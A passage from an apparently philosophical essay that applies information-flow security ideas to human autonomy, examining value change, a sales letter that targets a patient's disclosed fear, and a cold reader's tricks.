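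The 2017 calculus cannot represent this as a change in authority, because it fixes in advance who may act for whom. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* lists changes in human preferences over time among the problems that a better theory of boundaries should help with. His definitions allow for learning. A decision rule may update Ana's beliefs from her perceptions and store the result in her viscera, so the same rule can describe her before and after the statistics course. But a change in her values could be either new contents of her viscera under the old rule or a new rule. If every change that arrives through her senses counts as new contents, the sect has left her rule intact, just as the course did.

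In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change both what a person knows and what she cares about, such as becoming a parent. Beforehand, the person cannot know what the experience will be like for her or assume that her preferences will stay the same. Ana is therefore badly placed to authorise such a change in advance. Afterwards she knows what the experience is like, but the change helped to produce her approval.

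| Change | Did the earlier Ana authorise it? | Does the later Ana approve? |
|---|---|---|
| She takes a course to learn to love opera | Yes | Yes |
| She trains herself to be harder on people | Yes | No |
| Her parents send her to school at the age of five | No | Yes |
| A dinner invitation draws her into a sect | No | Yes |

If only the earlier Ana's endorsement counts, her schooling was a violation. If only the later Ana's counts, the sect did nothing wrong. If both must endorse, the schooling is again a violation. The earlier Ana endorsed neither the school nor the sect, and the later Ana endorses both, so no rule based only on these two selves' judgments can distinguish the two cases.

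A five-year-old already has some policy for accepting what others say. Sperber and colleagues report that children notice the misuse of a familiar word at sixteen months, and that three-year-olds seem to prefer well-meaning and accurate informants. But Fricker accepts that infants acquire their language and their picture of the world partly by simply trusting people, so she sees little hope of confirming testimony in general without relying on testimony. Everyone's policy for accepting testimony therefore includes some material that they took in without checking it.

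Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* describes how a person can work towards values she does not yet fully hold. A student who wants to love opera acts on reasons she knows to be imperfect versions of those she hopes to grasp later. She takes guidance from the person she is trying to become, and the change is partly her own work. This explains why the opera course is Ana's own in a way that the sect is not, since she went to the dinner without wanting to become a member. It explains less about the first years of school, when a child may have no such aim.

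The best reply is that Ana can authorise a process even when she cannot authorise its result. She does not know what she will value after the opera course, but she can choose the teacher, agree on the length and keep the right to stop. Her policy specifies who may change her, where and for how long, but not what she will come to think. We can use the same idea to distinguish the school from the sect. A good school teaches its pupils to find fault with what it taught them and eventually sends them away, while a sect may cut Ana off from anyone who would object.

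A right to stop a change is useless if the change removes the wish to stop it. Ana could ask her friend to visit after three months, whatever Ana says at the time. The later Ana might fairly complain that her earlier self is still deciding who visits her. Letting the friend ask questions is easier to defend than letting the friend take Ana home.

### True words aimed at a fear

Ana writes on a public page for patients that she is afraid of becoming too ill to live alone. A company that sells emergency alarms reads this and sends her a letter about people with her illness who fell at home and lay there for days. Every sentence in the letter is true. She buys an alarm she does not need and cannot afford.

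The company satisfies the formal conditions. Ana disclosed her fear unprompted, so the release was robust. The company can read its own letter, so the condition of transparent endorsement is met. The letter is sincere and the company knows its subject, so the company is trustworthy by Fricker's definition. Vigilance may not help either, because it is directed at misinformation and the letter contains none.

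Nonmalleable information flow protected Ana only while she kept her fear secret, because it prevents secrets from affecting whether an outsider can persuade her. Once she has published the fear, the condition allows it to influence what she accepts. She therefore loses this protection just when the company learns which fear to target.

Matching a letter to its reader's fear can make it much more persuasive. Suppose patients have one of four fears, all equally common, and a letter persuades 60% of the people whose fear it matches and 10% of the rest. A company that picks a letter at random persuades 22.5% of patients, while one that knows each patient's fear persuades 60%. Ana might receive the same letter from either company, so nobody could tell from its text which one sent it.

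Checking the letter's reasoning does not solve the problem. Sperber and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's point that someone who presents an argument wants the listener to be convinced by the premises, not by trust in the speaker. Ana could verify every premise in the letter and still not learn from it that such falls are rare at her stage of the illness, because the company chose which truths to include.

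One reply is to restrict how others may use what Ana disclosed. She described her fear to other patients to get their support, so using it to sell her an alarm may exceed her permission, on Dougherty's view, or break the norms of that setting, on Nissenbaum's. This reply fails when the persuader uses the knowledge for the purpose for which Ana shared it, as when she told a salesman about her fear while asking him for advice.

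Another reply is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the persuader had explained his method. The company's letter would then begin by telling Ana that it had picked these stories because she had written about her fear. If she would then have refused the alarm, her acceptance depended on something the company concealed. A doctor who chooses gentle words because Ana is frightened passes the test, since she would take his advice even if he told her why he spoke that way. The test wrongly passes some frightening letters, because they work even on people who know what the sender is doing, and it may wrongly fail a friend's tactful encouragement that would stop working once explained. But it does treat the hidden choice of message as the fault, which the other conditions ignore.

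### The cold reader

A cold reader is a performer who seems to know private facts about strangers. One tells Ana that he senses an older man with a J in his name, and something about the chest. She thinks of her uncle Jorge, who died of a heart attack, and goes home convinced that the performer knew about Jorge.

This resembles an opaque write, in which someone writes data that he cannot read, although the analogy is this report's own and not an established one. The caller who gave Ana's illness as "the one in her file" got the clinic to supply the answer for him. The cold reader gets Ana to do the same from her own memory:

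```
message := remark + memory;
belief  := endorse(message)
```

The remark is public and backed only by the reader, while the memory is secret and only Ana can read it. Only Ana can read the message that combines them, and she can trust it no more than she trusts the reader. The typing rule for transparent endorsement rejects the second line because the reader could not have read the whole message. Ana may endorse the remark alone, but she learns almost nothing from it.

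The reader's choice of letter matters only if Ana has a suitable memory:

| Remark | Ana has lost nobody with a J in his name | Ana has lost her uncle Jorge |
|---|---|---|
| "I sense a Z" | She is unimpressed | She is unimpressed |
| "I sense a J" | She is unimpressed | She believes that he knew about Jorge |

As in the flawed password checker, a secret determines how much an outsider's choice can achieve.

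The analogy breaks down in three places. The reader copies nothing and has no access to Ana's memory, so Ana performs the write herself. Her mistake also concerns the label more than the endorsement. The rule rejects the message because its label shows that her memory contributed to it, but Ana forgets her contribution and remembers the whole message as the reader's, and with that false label the endorsement would pass. Unlike a type system, human memory often does not carry labels along with the data.

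The third break is more serious, because listeners complete nearly everything they hear, and a rule against every message that a listener has completed would forbid ordinary conversation. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara asks Joan to bring champagne to a dinner, and Andy objects that champagne is expensive. "Joan has money", Barbara replies. Andy takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, though the words alone would be true of anyone with a few coins. Burge compares language to memory and holds that it preserves content passed from one mind to another. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) criticizes Burge on these grounds, and is cited by Sperber and colleagues, who think that listeners construct much of what they understand.

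The condition works better if it applies to the completed message. Barbara could have said outright that Joan can easily afford champagne, and she expected Andy to understand this. The cold reader could not have said that Ana's uncle Jorge died of a heart attack. Ana could therefore accept completed messages only when the speaker was in a position to state them himself.

She also has to avoid telling him the answer. If she exclaims "Jorge!", he knows the name and can use it in anything he then says about Jorge. He got the name by steering what she released, which robust declassification forbids. Ana would do better to keep quiet until he has finished, write down his exact words, and count how many of her friends they would fit.
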